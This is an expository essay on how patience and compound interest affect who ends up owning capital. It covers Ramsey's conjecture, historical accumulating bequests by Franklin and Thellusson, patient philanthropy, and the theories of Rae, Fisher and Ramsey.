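# Patience, Capital Accumulation and Whether the Most Patient End Up Owning Everything

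## How patience, saving and interest are related

Economists call people patient if they give future wellbeing nearly as much weight as wellbeing today. Patient people save more, and the interest on their savings makes further saving easier. If two people start with the same capital and differ only in patience, the more patient one will be somewhat richer after ten years and much richer after a hundred. The mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the most patient would eventually own nearly everything, and Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved him right for one idealised economy. But in a model with population growth, Bouché and Pakhnin found in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that less patient people can sometimes keep part of the capital.

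The "person" in these models is often something that outlives any human being, such as a family, an endowment, a country or, in some recent writing, an AI system. It must own things, decide how much to consume each year, and keep the same attitude to the future for as long as the model runs.

### Time preference and the discount factor

The rate of time preference (ρ) is the yearly rate at which an agent marks down future wellbeing only because it comes later, so a patient agent has a low ρ. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) uses "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty and changing tastes, and reserves "time preference" for preferring wellbeing sooner. Someone who spends his savings because he expects thieves to take them is discounting the future, but he may be perfectly patient. The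 effective discount rate is ρ plus the yearly chance of losing what one saved, so a saver with a ρ of 1% who faces a 2% yearly risk of losing everything will plan roughly like a saver with a ρ of 3% who faces no such risk.

The discount factor, β = 1/(1 + ρ), measures the same attitude. It is the weight an agent gives to wellbeing one year ahead. A ρ of 1% gives a β of about 0.990, and a ρ of 3% gives about 0.971. This small difference compounds because the weights multiply from year to year. Wellbeing fifty years ahead counts for 61% of its full value to an agent with a ρ of 1%, but only 23% to an agent with a ρ of 3%.

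If u(c) is the wellbeing that an agent gets from consuming c in a year, the agent ranks plans by the sum

u(c₀) + βu(c₁) + β²u(c₂) + …

and picks the plan with the highest total that it can afford. Paul Samuelson proposed this formula in a five-page article of 1937. As Frederick and colleagues tell it, he squeezed a century of psychological speculation about saving into one number, and he himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. Experiments have since gone against virtually every assumption of the model in at least some situations, and estimates of people's discount rates vary enormously between studies. The results below are therefore about agents who have a single, constant ρ. How far real people resemble them is a separate, empirical matter.

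(The letters are a nuisance for anyone who goes on to the original papers. Some economists write ρ for aversion to risk, and some write β for the discount rate where it here means the discount factor.)

### The Euler equation

The saver's decision depends on β and on the interest rate r, which is the yearly return on a unit saved. It also depends on diminishing marginal utility, meaning that an extra unit of consumption adds less wellbeing the more a person already consumes. The symbol u′(c) denotes the wellbeing that one extra unit adds at consumption level c.

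Now take an agent with one unit to spare. If she consumes it this year, she gains u′(c₁). If she saves it, she has 1 + r units next year, each of which adds u′(c₂), and she weights next year by β, so the gain as seen from today is β(1 + r)u′(c₂). Lujan (2025), in *Intertemporal Choice*, gives the argument that finishes the derivation. If the first gain is larger than the second, the agent could do better by saving a little less, and if the second is larger, by saving a little more. Either way her plan was not the best one. In the best plan the two must be equal:

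u′(c₁) = β(1 + r) u′(c₂)

This is the Euler equation, which determines how fast consumption should rise or fall from one year to the next. The level of consumption depends instead on how much the agent has in total.

The simplest case is log utility, u(c) = ln c, where a 10% rise in consumption adds the same wellbeing whether one is rich or poor. Then u′(c) = 1/c, and the equation becomes c₂/c₁ = β(1 + r). At an interest rate of 5%, a patient agent with a ρ of 1% consumes less at first than an agent with a ρ of 3%, but its consumption grows by about 4% a year, compared with about 2% for the less patient agent.

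Other utility functions bring in one more quantity, the elasticity of intertemporal substitution or EIS, which measures how strongly an agent shifts consumption to later dates when the interest rate rises. An agent with a low EIS dislikes uneven consumption and responds little. In continuous time the Euler equation then takes a form that Sørensen (2022), in *The effect of interest rates on consumption*, derives as an approximation for yearly data:

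growth rate of consumption = EIS × (r − ρ)

Log utility is the case where the EIS is 1. With an EIS of one half, the patient agent above would plan for consumption to grow by 2% a year instead of 4%. Whatever the EIS, an agent plans for consumption to grow if r is above ρ and to shrink if r is below ρ.

### From 1% of the wealth to half of it

An agent with log utility who lives on her capital W alone spends the share 1 − β of it each year, which is very nearly ρ. If she always spends the share s, the remaining (1 − s)W grows with interest to (1 − s)(1 + r)W, and next year she spends the share s of that. Her spending thus grows by the factor (1 − s)(1 + r). The Euler equation requires it to grow by the factor β(1 + r), so 1 − s = β and s = 1 − β.

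With log utility, the share of wealth a person spends does not depend on the interest rate. A higher rate encourages saving by making future consumption cheaper, but it also encourages spending by making the saver richer, and the two effects cancel exactly. Johns Hopkins University's *Consumption Under Perfect Foresight and CRRA Utility* covers the general case of CRRA utility functions, which have a constant elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS). It gives a spending share of roughly r − EIS × (r − ρ), where r is the interest rate and ρ is the rate of time preference. This reduces to ρ when the EIS is 1, as it is with log utility.

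Suppose two groups of savers have discount rates (ρ) of 1% and 3%. The first spends about 1% of its wealth each year and the second about 3%, and both earn interest at rate r on the rest. Their wealth grows at r − 1% and r − 3%, so whatever r is, the ratio of the first group's wealth to the second's rises by 2% a year. If the patient group starts with 1% of the total, that ratio must rise from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1 before the group owns half, which takes ln(99)/0.02, or about 230 years.

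Here is the same contest at three interest rates, with starting fortunes of 1 and 99:

| Interest rate | Patient group: yearly growth | Patient group: wealth after 230 years | Less patient group: yearly growth | Less patient group: wealth after 230 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4% | about 9,900 | +2% | about 9,850 |
| 2% | +1% | about 10 | −1% | about 10 |
| 0.5% | −0.5% | about 0.3 | −2.5% | about 0.3 |

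The patient group owns only 7% of the total after a century and about 35% after two, then passes 80% by the year 300 and reaches 99% around the year 460. Nobody lives that long, which is why Hayashi (2019), in *Investment in time preference and long-run distribution*, mentions that the long-lived households in these models can be read as families. On that reading, the example needs 230 years of heirs who are all as patient as the founder, which is a much stronger assumption than one patient founder.

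The figure is also sensitive to the EIS. If both groups have an EIS of one half, the gap in growth rates is only 1% a year and the patient group needs about 460 years to reach half. The interest rate still cancels out of that gap, but it matters once the groups differ in their EIS, and the more patient group may then grow more slowly. If the patient group's EIS is one quarter and the other group's stays at 1, then at an interest rate of 5% the patient group's wealth grows at 1% and the less patient group's at 2%. Below an interest rate of about 3.7%, the patient group's wealth grows faster again.

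The model limits how patient an agent can be. If ρ is zero, an agent with log utility who follows the spending rule spends nothing in any year, so the rule gives no usable plan for consumption. In the Johns Hopkins University notes, the problem therefore has a solution only if the agent has some minimum degree of impatience.

### Shares, amounts and survival

The claim that the patient "end up owning everything" concerns only their share of total wealth, which can grow while the amount they own shrinks. In the bottom row of the table, the patient group goes from 1% of the wealth to half of it while losing two thirds of what it had. In the top row, the less patient group's share falls by half of the total, but the group ends up about a hundred times richer than it began. One can also measure a fortune against wages. If wages grow by 3% a year, a fortune growing at 2% shrinks relative to a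 year's pay.

*Market Selection and Asymmetric Information* (Mailath and Sandroni, 2000) defines three terms for financial markets that are useful here. An agent vanishes if its share of wealth converges to zero as time goes to infinity, and survives if it does not vanish. An agent dominates if all the other rational agents vanish, in which case its own share goes to one, leaving aside any irrational agents. Survival is a much weaker condition than dominance. Two groups with the same ρ both survive and neither dominates, and a family whose share falls from half to a twentieth and stays there has survived. In the example, the patient group dominates and the other vanishes at any interest rate, but at 5% the vanishing group still grows richer for ever, even as its share of wealth falls towards zero.

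### What happens when the interest rate can move

The example holds the interest rate, r, fixed no matter how much the savers accumulate. This assumption is harmless for a single household but hard to defend for a group that owns half the capital in the economy. Capital has diminishing returns, so as the number of machines and buildings per worker grows, each additional one earns less and the interest rate tends to fall.

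Hayashi describes the two situations. With a fixed interest rate, households with ρ above r see their wealth shrink towards zero, while those with ρ below r see it grow without limit. With a falling interest rate, the economy may settle into a steady state, in which capital, prices and consumption no longer change. By the Euler equation, an agent who is free to borrow and save holds consumption constant only when r = ρ. Since r is the same for everybody, no interest rate can satisfy this condition for two groups with different ρ. Suppose r starts at 5% in the economy of the example. Both groups accumulate, and r falls. At 3% the less patient group stops growing, but the more patient group still grows at 2% a year, which pushes r down further. At 1% the more patient group also stops growing, and by then the less patient group is running down its wealth by 2% a year. In the long run, this also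 rules out the reversal that a difference in EIS could cause, because once r has fallen to the lowest ρ, every other agent's wealth is shrinking whatever its EIS.

That is the intuition behind Ramsey's conjecture, though it is not a proof. The example leaves out risk, death, taxes and wages. A household with no capital can still live on its wages, and how badly it fares depends on the borrowing constraint, the limit on how far an agent may go into debt. If the household can borrow freely against future wages, it gradually commits more and more of them to repaying debt, and its consumption heads towards zero. If it cannot borrow at all, it ends up owning nothing and consuming its wages.

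### Patience, saving and returns

People who save a lot are not always patient. Lujan shows that, with no uncertainty and no limit on borrowing, two people with the same lifetime resources and the same ρ will follow the same path of consumption even if one earns early in life and the other late. The early earner, such as a professional footballer, must then save heavily, while the late earner, such as a medical student, must borrow, even though they are equally patient.

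Expected wages can affect saving more than anything else does. The Johns Hopkins University notes give the example of a worker with no assets, an EIS of one half, a ρ of 4%, and wages that will grow by 2% a year for ever. At an interest rate of 4%, this worker wants to spend twice his current wage and borrow the difference. At 3%, with the same patience, he wants to spend three and a half times his wage, because future pay is worth more in today's money. By contrast, risk increases saving, because a household that fears job loss builds up a buffer even if it is quite impatient. Simply asking people whether they would take $100 now or $120 in a year does not isolate patience either. *Measuring Time Preferences*, a review in the *Journal of Economic Literature*, concludes that factors distinct from underlying time preference drive part of such choices.

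The effects of patience are also easily confused with those of higher returns. Under log utility an agent's wealth grows at its own return minus its own ρ, so earning two percentage points more has the same effect on growth as having a ρ two points lower. An investor with a ρ of 3% who earns 7% therefore keeps pace with one who has a ρ of 1% and earns 5%. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) study market selection, the process by which trading shifts wealth towards some kinds of trader and away from others. Higher returns drive this process, but Blume and Easley warn that high expected returns are no guide to whether a trader can survive. Compounding is part of the reason. An investment that either gains 60% or loses 50% each year, with equal chances, has an expected return of 5% a year. But a gain and a loss together turn 100 into 80, and someone who keeps all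 their wealth in this investment will almost certainly be ruined in the long run. How much such risks matter depends partly on whether markets are complete, meaning that people can insure against or bet on every future contingency.

A family whose share of its country's wealth rose from 1% to half in 230 years could therefore have discounted the future at a rate two percentage points lower than everyone else's, or earned a return two points higher. We could not tell which from the record of its fortune alone.

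## Bequests left to compound, 1772 to the present

A saver who doubts that his heirs will be as patient as he is can leave his money to trustees and forbid them to spend it before a distant date. People have tried this since the eighteenth century, and enough records survive to estimate how fast the money grew.

### Price's penny

Richard Price (1772), in *An Appeal to the Public, on the Subject of the National Debt*, calculated that one penny lent at 5% compound interest at the birth of Christ would have been worth more than 150 million earths of solid gold by his own day. At simple interest, where the interest itself earns nothing, the same penny would have earned seven shillings and fourpence halfpenny. Over 1,770 years at 5% compound interest, a sum multiplies by about 3 × 10³⁷. Nobody can have earned 5% without a break for anywhere near that long.

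Price, a minister who also wrote about annuities, was mainly concerned with the British government's debt. In 1716 Parliament had set up a sinking fund to pay it off. Whenever the fund paid off a debt, the interest the government saved was supposed to go back into the fund and pay off more. Price calculated that £200,000 a year, used this way at 5%, would clear £262 million of debt in 86 years, but only £28 million if ministers took the fund's income for other purposes every second year. A fund that compounds in only half the years grows at about half the rate, which over 86 years reduces the total by about nine tenths.

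Price thought states could gain far more from compounding than individuals could, because a century is a short time in the life of a kingdom. But by his account, ministers took and spent the fund's whole income in most years, even though Parliament had declared the fund's purpose a fundamental law of the realm.

### Franklin's loans to young tradesmen

Benjamin Franklin, in the *Codicil to his Will* (1789), left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to gather interest for 200 years. He got the idea from a parody of him by the French writer Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour, in which a man leaves a small sum to gather interest for 500 years. According to Commonplace Facts (2017), Franklin wrote to Mathon de la Cour that this was a wonderful idea.

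Franklin wanted the managers in each city to lend the money at 5% to married tradesmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship there. Each could borrow between £15 and £60 and had to repay a tenth of the principal every year, with interest, which the managers would lend out again. He expected each fund to hold £131,000 after a hundred years. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and leave £31,000 to compound for another century. He expected that to grow to £4,061,000, which the city and the state would share.

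Franklin died in 1790. Sitkoff (2005), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, puts the Boston trust at less than $5 million two hundred years later and the Philadelphia trust at less than half of that. My Modern Met gives about $4.5 million and $2 million, which fits. At the old exchange rate £1,000 was worth $4,444, so the yearly growth works out as follows:

| | Value after 200 years | Yearly growth, start to finish | Yearly growth, allowing for the withdrawal at 100 years |
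|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin's plan | about $18 million | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Boston | about $4.5 million | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Philadelphia | about $2 million | 3.1% | 3.8% |

The last column assumes that both cities took out the planned share, about 76%, at the halfway point. None of the figures corrects for the rise in prices since 1790. (An investing book that My Money Blog quotes has each city receiving about $20 million, which is close to what Franklin planned and several times what either city got.)

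On these figures, Boston's returns fell short of 5% by only about 0.7 percentage points a year, but that was enough to leave the fund three quarters below the planned sum. Under Franklin's terms, the managers could earn at most 5%, so they could not make up for idle money or defaults with higher returns elsewhere. Franklin seems to have recognized this, since he hoped that no part of the money would ever be "dead". He also meant the managers to work unpaid, which should have kept fees low.

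Franklin's plan called for the money to be spent at the end. In 1990, the Pennsylvania legislature used some of the Philadelphia money to create funds at several foundations, according to Snopes' *Did Ben Franklin Leave $2,000 Each to Boston and Philadelphia?*. The Franklin Institute, the science museum named after him, received $850,000, according to its *Benjamin Franklin's Donor Story*.

### Thellusson's will

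Peter Thellusson, a Genevan merchant banker who settled in London, tried something similar for his own descendants. He had made his fortune in trade and finance, including loans to slave plantations in the Caribbean. When he died in 1797, his family reported an estate of nearly £1 million, but in *Slavery Connections of Brodsworth Hall (1600-c.1830)*, Seymour and Haggerty (2010) accept the legal historian Patrick Polden's view that £700,000 is more realistic.

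Thellusson left comparatively small legacies to his wife and children and put the rest in trust. The trustees had to reinvest all the income for as long as any of the three sons and six grandsons who survived him was alive. The fortune would go to the eldest male descendants of his sons once the last of the nine had died.

One well-known forecast was that £600,000 would grow to between £19 million and £38.4 million. At 5%, reaching the lower figure takes 71 years and the higher one 85. The last grandson died in 1856, after 59 years. Even perfect compounding at 5% would by then have turned £700,000 into only about £12 million. So part of the scare came from assuming either a very long wait or a very good return.

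The trust did far worse than that. Polden, whom Sitkoff quotes, says nearly sixty years of accumulation had not produced one million pounds. That figure may be slightly low. Charles Sabine Augustus Thellusson, one of the two men who inherited in 1859, received estates that brought in between £16,000 and £17,000 a year, according to Seymour and Haggerty. If land yielded 3%, his half was worth about £550,000, and the whole perhaps a little over a million. On either estimate, the fortune had grown by less than 1% a year.

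Low returns explain a good part of this. Thellusson had told his trustees to buy English land, and by 1834 they had bought 22,500 acres for £734,000, in Polden's view at higher than average prices. They put surplus rents into Bank annuities that paid a nominal 3%. At 3%, £700,000 would have become about £4 million in 59 years. Low returns therefore explain, very roughly, the gap between £12 million and £4 million, but something else must explain the gap between £4 million and £1 million.

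*Winged Riches* (1859), published in The Times shortly before the final judgment, concluded that the estate was "not much larger" than when Thellusson left it, and blamed the lawyers. Thellusson's family contested the will at once. The Lord Chancellor called it "unkind and illiberal" but upheld it in 1799, and the House of Lords agreed in 1805. A second lawsuit put the trust under the direction of the Court of Chancery for sixty years. The death of the last grandson set off four more suits, over whether the "eldest" descendant meant the one from the senior line or the oldest man.

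Litigation was probably not the only cause, though. Seymour and Haggerty report that his English estates brought in £37,274 in rents and profits from his death to July 1819. Taxes, repairs, the upkeep of the mansion and the running of a farm took £23,747 of that, or nearly two thirds. In 1810 the court also approved £4,697 for furniture, linen and china in a house that the trustees and sons used only for limited periods.

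Lawyers and upkeep seem to have cost the trust something over 2% a year. A trust that spends nothing on its beneficiaries but loses 2% a year to costs grows no faster than the wealth of an owner with log utility, no costs and a ρ of 2%. If its costs were low enough, an accumulating trust would gain on owners who earn the same returns but spend some of them. Sitkoff therefore goes too far in saying that such a trust can amass disproportionate wealth only if it outperforms all other investments, but is right that trusts pay fees and commissions that outright owners avoid, especially when a court supervises them.

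### The Accumulations Act and the rule against perpetuities

Parliament did not wait to see whether the forecasts came true. In 1800, between the two rulings on the will, it passed the Accumulations Act, which gave anyone setting up a trust a choice of four limits on how long the trustees could hold back and reinvest the income:

- the life of the person who set up the trust
- 21 years from that person's death
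- the childhood of anyone living or conceived at that death
- the childhood of anyone who would be entitled to the income as an adult

The Act did not apply to Thellusson's own will, so it did not contribute to the damage to his fortune, but it did stop others from copying him. Several American states passed similar laws, and in 1849 a Pennsylvania judge feared that such a trust might "draw into its vortex all the property in the state". His fear was more or less the Ramsey conjecture of 1928, with a trust in place of the patient household.

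The older rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed from a case of 1682, limits how far ahead an owner can decide who will get his property. A gift is valid only if it must take effect or fail no later than 21 years after the death of somebody who was alive when the owner made it. The usual justification is that nobody can foresee circumstances much further ahead than that. Thellusson's lawyers had kept within the rule by tying the trust to nine people who were already alive, and the House of Lords held that he could have income accumulated for as long as he could lawfully postpone the choice of an owner.

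Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005), in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds*, report that many US states had abolished the rule against perpetuities since 1986 so that donors could exploit a loophole in the federal estate tax. Sitkoff counted twenty such states in 2005 and estimated that about $100 billion of trust assets had moved to them by 2003. He and Schanzenbach could not tell how much of it was in trusts meant to last for ever, which lawyers often call dynasty trusts.

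But a perpetual trust does not have to compound forever. Its trustees may pay out the income every year, and American courts had long held that they could accumulate it only for as long as the perpetuities rule allowed. Sitkoff expected this neglected rule on accumulation to matter more once states gave up the perpetuities rule itself. In states that kept the perpetuities rule, it could still defeat a bequest. In 2004 a Texas court struck down one that was to accumulate for 346 years and then provide a million-dollar trust fund for every American adult. The court decided that this purpose was not charitable, so the bequest lacked a charitable trust's exemption from both rules.

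### Patient philanthropy

The economist Philip Trammell has made a modern case for using that freedom. His *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) considers a giver who supports the same cause as other funders but discounts the future less than they do. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (2021), he finds that, in a variety of circumstances, the patient funder's best response is to invest everything and give nothing for a long time. The intuition is that impatient funders will pay for the early years anyway, so the patient funder's money does more good later. In *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more*, an interview by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), Trammell also argues that later givers will know more about what works. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, set up a Patient Philanthropy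 Fund along these lines in 2021.

The financial part of the argument is easy to write down. An online essay, *A simple case for patient philanthropy*, assumes that the recipients have log utility and an income y that grows at the rate g. A gift of s today adds ln(1 + s/y) to their wellbeing. If the giver invests at the rate r and waits t years, the gift has grown to s(1 + r)ᵗ and the recipients' income to y(1 + g)ᵗ, so the gain becomes

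ln(1 + (s/y) × ((1 + r)/(1 + g))ᵗ)

This rises with t whenever r is above g. With a return of 5% and income growth of 3%, a small gift does about 2.6 times as much good after fifty years as it would today. But if the fund's running costs were like those of Thellusson's trust, its net return would fall below 3% and waiting would make the gift less useful. Even a well-run fund may lose everything to confiscation, as religious and military orders did.

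*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025) makes a different objection, that the poor can invest too. If a donor gives them $10 billion now and they put it in a global index fund returning 7% a year, it will grow to $8.68 trillion in a century without a foundation's help. If they would rather spend the money now, the donor who waits is overriding their choice. One can answer that people alive today may discount their great-grandchildren's wellbeing, and that a donor who gives everybody equal weight has no reason to do the same. The disagreement is then about whose ρ should count, which a higher return on the investment does not settle.

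People also disagree about what the history of endowments shows. In an online exchange, *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, one participant pointed to the many that failed, including Islamic charitable endowments, or waqfs. Trammell replied partly that some of them may never have been intended to last. Another reply was that even if a very long list of endowments failed, a new one could still have a worthwhile chance of surviving for a thousand years. That seems right, and a few survivors could make up for many failures if they grew fast enough. But Franklin's two trusts and Thellusson's all lasted their full term, and the most successful of them, Boston's, reached about a quarter of the sum Franklin had planned.

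## Rae, Fisher and Ramsey on who ends up owning capital, 1834 to 1930

Franklin and Thellusson wrote instructions to stop other people from spending their money. John Rae (1834), in *Statement of Some New Principles on the Subject of Political Economy*, tried to explain why some people save without such instructions, and why some people and countries accumulate more than others. He had left Europe for the Canadian backwoods, and he wrote the book mainly to attack Adam Smith's case for free trade.

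### Rae's "effective desire of accumulation"

Rae used the word "instrument" for anything people make now to supply later wants, such as a field of maize, a loom or a house. He ranked instruments by how long they take to return double their cost. Order A takes one year, a return of 100%. Order D takes four years, or 19% a year, and order G takes seven, or 10% a year. How slow a return people will accept depends on their "effective desire of accumulation", his term for their willingness to give up a smaller good now for a larger one later.

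This is closer to the effective discount rate than to ρ, because Rae counted danger among the things that weaken the desire. He thought sailors and soldiers spend freely because they may die soon. Besides security, he thought habits of reflection and affection for other people strengthen the desire. Someone who cares only about himself has little reason to provide for years he may never see, but a parent has a reason to. Rae wrote that if life lasted for ever and reason alone guided us, we would give a pleasure a hundred years away the same attention as one a hundred minutes away.

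He then compared societies. In Indian villages along the St Lawrence, fertile cleared land lay untilled, although the villagers sometimes went hungry. The same villagers grew maize on nearby islands and weeded it carefully. Rae concluded that they were put off by the wait rather than the work, since maize could be harvested within months and the islands needed no fence against cattle. Travellers reported that farmers in China built floating gardens beside undrained swamps. Rae put Chinese instruments at about order D, based on a gazette of 1725 in which three bushels of rice at harvest were treated as worth four in spring. The Dutch, at the other extreme, had once lent to their government at 2%.

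This is weak evidence about patience. Rae inferred a people's character largely from its interest rates and buildings, then used that character to explain the same rates and buildings. Villagers who had already lost most of their country to settlers might also have had good reason not to invest in fences.

Rae's argument about individuals within one society is much better. Suppose a wood will yield £100 of timber in ten years and the market rate of interest is 5%, so the wood sells for about £61. An owner who discounts at 10% values it at £39 and sells. A buyer who discounts at 3% values it at £74 and buys. Each gains by their own valuation, and the more patient of the two now owns the wood. In this way, Rae argued, people whose desire of accumulation is below the average "are gradually reduced to poverty", and their property passes to the frugal.

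Who ends up owning capital depends on how patient people are compared with their neighbours. Rae thought that a labourer who never considered saving in England would start saving in North America, where returns were higher.

Rae expected the frugal and the prodigal to balance each other, leaving returns in the country about where they were. But his argument can be applied again to the owners who remain. Once everyone with below-average patience has sold what they own, the average among the remaining owners is higher, so some people who used to be above it are now below it and sell too. After enough rounds, only the most patient own anything.

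Rae also saw impatience in what the poor bought. One hat costs four days' labour and lasts a year, while a better one costs six and a half and lasts two. The extra two and a half days save four days' labour a year later, a return of 60%. Rae took a labourer who bought the cheaper hat to have a very weak desire of accumulation. But a labourer who has only five days' wages and cannot borrow the rest will buy the cheaper hat however patient he is.

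### Fisher on lending and the causes of patience

The American economist Irving Fisher dedicated *The Theory of Interest* (1930) to Rae and to the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk. He had published an earlier version of the theory in 1907, and he wrote that Rae had at least foreshadowed every essential part of it. Economists had usually used the "distribution" of wealth to mean the division of national income between broad categories such as wages and rent. Fisher wanted to explain instead why some individuals are rich and others poor.

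His explanation is based on the loan market. Suppose two people have the same income, but one would pay 10% to have a dollar this year instead of next, and the other would accept 4%. If the market rate is 6%, the first borrows and the second lends. Borrowing leaves the first with more this year and less next year, so the rate he would pay for another dollar today falls, and he stops borrowing when it reaches 6%. Lending has the opposite effect on the second, whose rate rises to 6%. At the margin the two then look equally impatient, but the first owes part of his future income to the second.

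Fisher concluded that such exchanges "in large part" cause the unequal distribution of capital. He thought that if everybody lived as a hermit, people would find it much harder to build up or use up a fortune. He seems right about the mechanism, but he did not measure how much of the actual inequality it explains. He wrote that the facts were too meagre and too mixed up to verify any theory of interest.

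Fisher used "impatience" to mean the premium a person puts on a dollar today over a dollar next year. It differs from ρ because it also depends partly on what he expects to earn. If someone has log utility, a ρ of only 1% and an income that will double in ten years, then before he borrows anything, he will want about 8% interest to give up a dollar now.

Fisher listed six personal traits that also affect this premium: foresight, self-control, habit, expectation of life, concern for other people, and fashion. He thought love of one's children was probably the most powerful force keeping interest rates low, and noted that Americans had insured their lives for more than $100 billion. Habit could work against accumulation, since rich men's sons grow used to spending.

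Fisher also believed that poverty itself makes people impatient, because their present needs are more urgent. They run down what capital they have, become poorer, and so become more impatient still. He noted that the very poor have to choose clothes by price, which answers Rae's point about the hat. If Fisher was right, the wealth gap between two people with the same character but different starting fortunes could grow, and the owners of capital might be patient because they were rich. A model in which everyone has a fixed ρ rules this out.

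Fisher recognised exceptions, such as thrifty French peasants. He also recalled that opponents of postal savings banks in England had argued that the poor were too spendthrift to use them. Gladstone replied that saving would become the fashion once people had the opportunity, and by Fisher's account he was right.

Like Rae, Fisher ranked whole peoples by their thrift, often in racial terms that his evidence could not support. But he disagreed with Rae about China. Both knew that Chinese emigrants often grew rich. Rae thought the emigrants were less patient than Europeans but more patient than their new neighbours in tropical Asia. Fisher thought they had been frugal all along, but that arbitrary governors and the demands of the clan had made saving pointless at home. On his view, the emigrants kept the same ρ but escaped a high risk of losing their savings, which would also explain their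 success.

### How much a nation should save

Two years before Fisher's second book, Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation ought to save. He assumed that the nation lasts for ever and that its population and tastes never change. He also assumed that no war or earthquake destroys its capital, and that no later generation selfishly consumes what earlier ones saved. He did not consider how the nation divides its income among its people.

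Ramsey refused to discount later wellbeing. He called the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to "weakness of the imagination", but argued the point no further. The economist A. C. Pigou had already taken a similar view. HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise* summarises Pigou's view as the claim that time preference is a personal weakness with no place in a judgement about what ought to happen. Ramsey's objection does not apply to discounting a benefit because it may never arrive. He had assumed that there were no such dangers, and he named wars and earthquakes as the most serious thing his theory left out.

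Without discounting, the total wellbeing of a nation that lasts for ever may be infinite under many different plans, and then one cannot rank the plans by their totals. Ramsey got round this by assuming that wellbeing has a ceiling, which he called Bliss, or B. He then looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from Bliss, added up over all future time. That total can be finite if the nation reaches Bliss or approaches it fast enough. (Log utility has no ceiling, which is why a saver with log utility and a ρ of zero has no usable plan.)

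His answer, leaving out labour, is

saving × u′(c) = B − u(c)

In words, the yearly rate of saving, multiplied by the wellbeing from one extra pound of consumption, should equal the gap between Bliss and present wellbeing.

John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a quick way to derive the rule. Suppose the nation ought to save £z this year, and spends £1 of it instead. It gains u′(c), but needs about 1/z of a year longer to save the full £z, which delays everything afterwards by the same amount. The nation therefore gets 1/z of a year less of Bliss and 1/z of a year more of its present condition, and so loses (B − u(c))/z. If the original plan was the best one, the gain equals the loss, and multiplying both by z gives the rule.

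In his own derivation, Ramsey measures progress in capital instead of years. The nation spends some time below Bliss while it saves each additional pound, and the shortfall per pound is (B − u(c)) divided by the rate of saving. Consuming more reduces both B − u(c) and the rate of saving. At each level of capital, the best level of consumption makes this ratio as small as possible, and that level satisfies the same equation.

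To show how much saving this requires, Ramsey made up some figures for a family:

| Yearly spending | Wellbeing |
|---|---|
| £150 | 2 |
| £200 | 3 |
| £300 | 4 |
| £500 | 5 |
| £1,000 | 6 |
| £2,000 | 7 |
| £5,000 | 8 (Bliss) |

Under Ramsey's rule, a family with an income of £500 should spend £200 and save £300. At £200 its wellbeing is 3, which is 5 short of Bliss, and an extra pound of spending adds about 1/60. The rule holds because 300 × 1/60 = 5. Ramsey admitted that saving 60% of income was far more than anyone would normally suggest. The result depends on invented numbers, above all on how far away Bliss is. He thought population growth would be a reason to save even more. Inventions could justify saving either more or less, since they create new wants but also make income easier to earn.

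The interest rate does not appear in the rule at all. Ramsey thought this its most remarkable feature, and discounting removes it. Keynes's shortcut also fails then, because a delayed Bliss is worth less than a prompt one, so Ramsey went back to the Euler equation. For people who live on their capital and have a constant EIS below 1, his method gives the share of income they should save as

EIS × (r − ρ)/r

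With an EIS of one half, they save half their income if ρ is zero, whatever the interest rate. At an interest rate of 5%, they save 40% if ρ is 1% and 20% if ρ is 3%.

Ramsey insisted that the discount rate, ρ, stay constant over time. If people in 1928 had used a higher rate for the next fifty years than for later ones, they would have compared 2000 with 2050 at the lower rate. People alive in 2000 would have made the same comparison at the higher rate, and might have spent what their ancestors meant them to save.

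### Bliss for the thrifty, subsistence for the rest

In the last part of the paper, Ramsey asked what determines the interest rate, r. If everyone has the same ρ, the economy normally reaches equilibrium when r has fallen to ρ. He warned that this might take centuries.

He then let people differ in ρ, but assumed they cared nothing for their heirs. Each person starts work with no capital and dies with none. The patient save when young and spend their savings as they age, while the impatient may borrow when young and repay later. Patient people hold more capital on average, but their share does not keep growing, because every generation starts with nothing.

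The result changes completely in the final case, where families live for ever and each has its own constant ρ. Ramsey assumed that a family reaches Bliss at some finite income x₁ and cannot survive on less than x₂. Suppose the economy is in equilibrium, with every family's consumption constant. By the Euler equation, a family whose ρ is below r wants its consumption to keep rising, so it can be standing still only if it has reached Bliss. A family whose ρ is above r wants to consume more now and less later, so it can be standing still only at subsistence. Ramsey ignored the few families whose ρ exactly equals r. If m of the n families have a ρ below r, total income must be

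m × x₁ + (n − m) × x₂

More capital raises the nation's income but lowers r. A lower r leaves fewer families in the first group, which reduces the total income families need. In general, therefore, only one level of capital makes the nation's income equal that total. Ramsey's paper ends with society split this way, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

In an invented example, 100 families each earn £200 a year in wages, Bliss is £1,000 a year and subsistence is £100. The interest rate is 4%, and 20 thrifty families have a ρ below that. They own all of the nation's capital, £200,000, which brings in £8,000 a year. Each of the other 80 families has borrowed £2,500 from them, the most it can owe and still subsist, and pays £100 a year in interest, half its wages. Each thrifty family thus reaches Bliss, with £200 in wages, £400 from capital and £400 from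 its debtors.

This differs slightly from what economists now call the Ramsey conjecture. All 20 thrifty families keep their wealth, even if some have a ρ of 1% and others a ρ of 3%, because none of them wants more than £1,000 a year. Without that ceiling, their saving would push r down to the lowest ρ, and only the most patient would own anything. The division also depends on the discounting that Ramsey had condemned, because if every family had a ρ of zero and r were above zero, all of them would have to be at Bliss.

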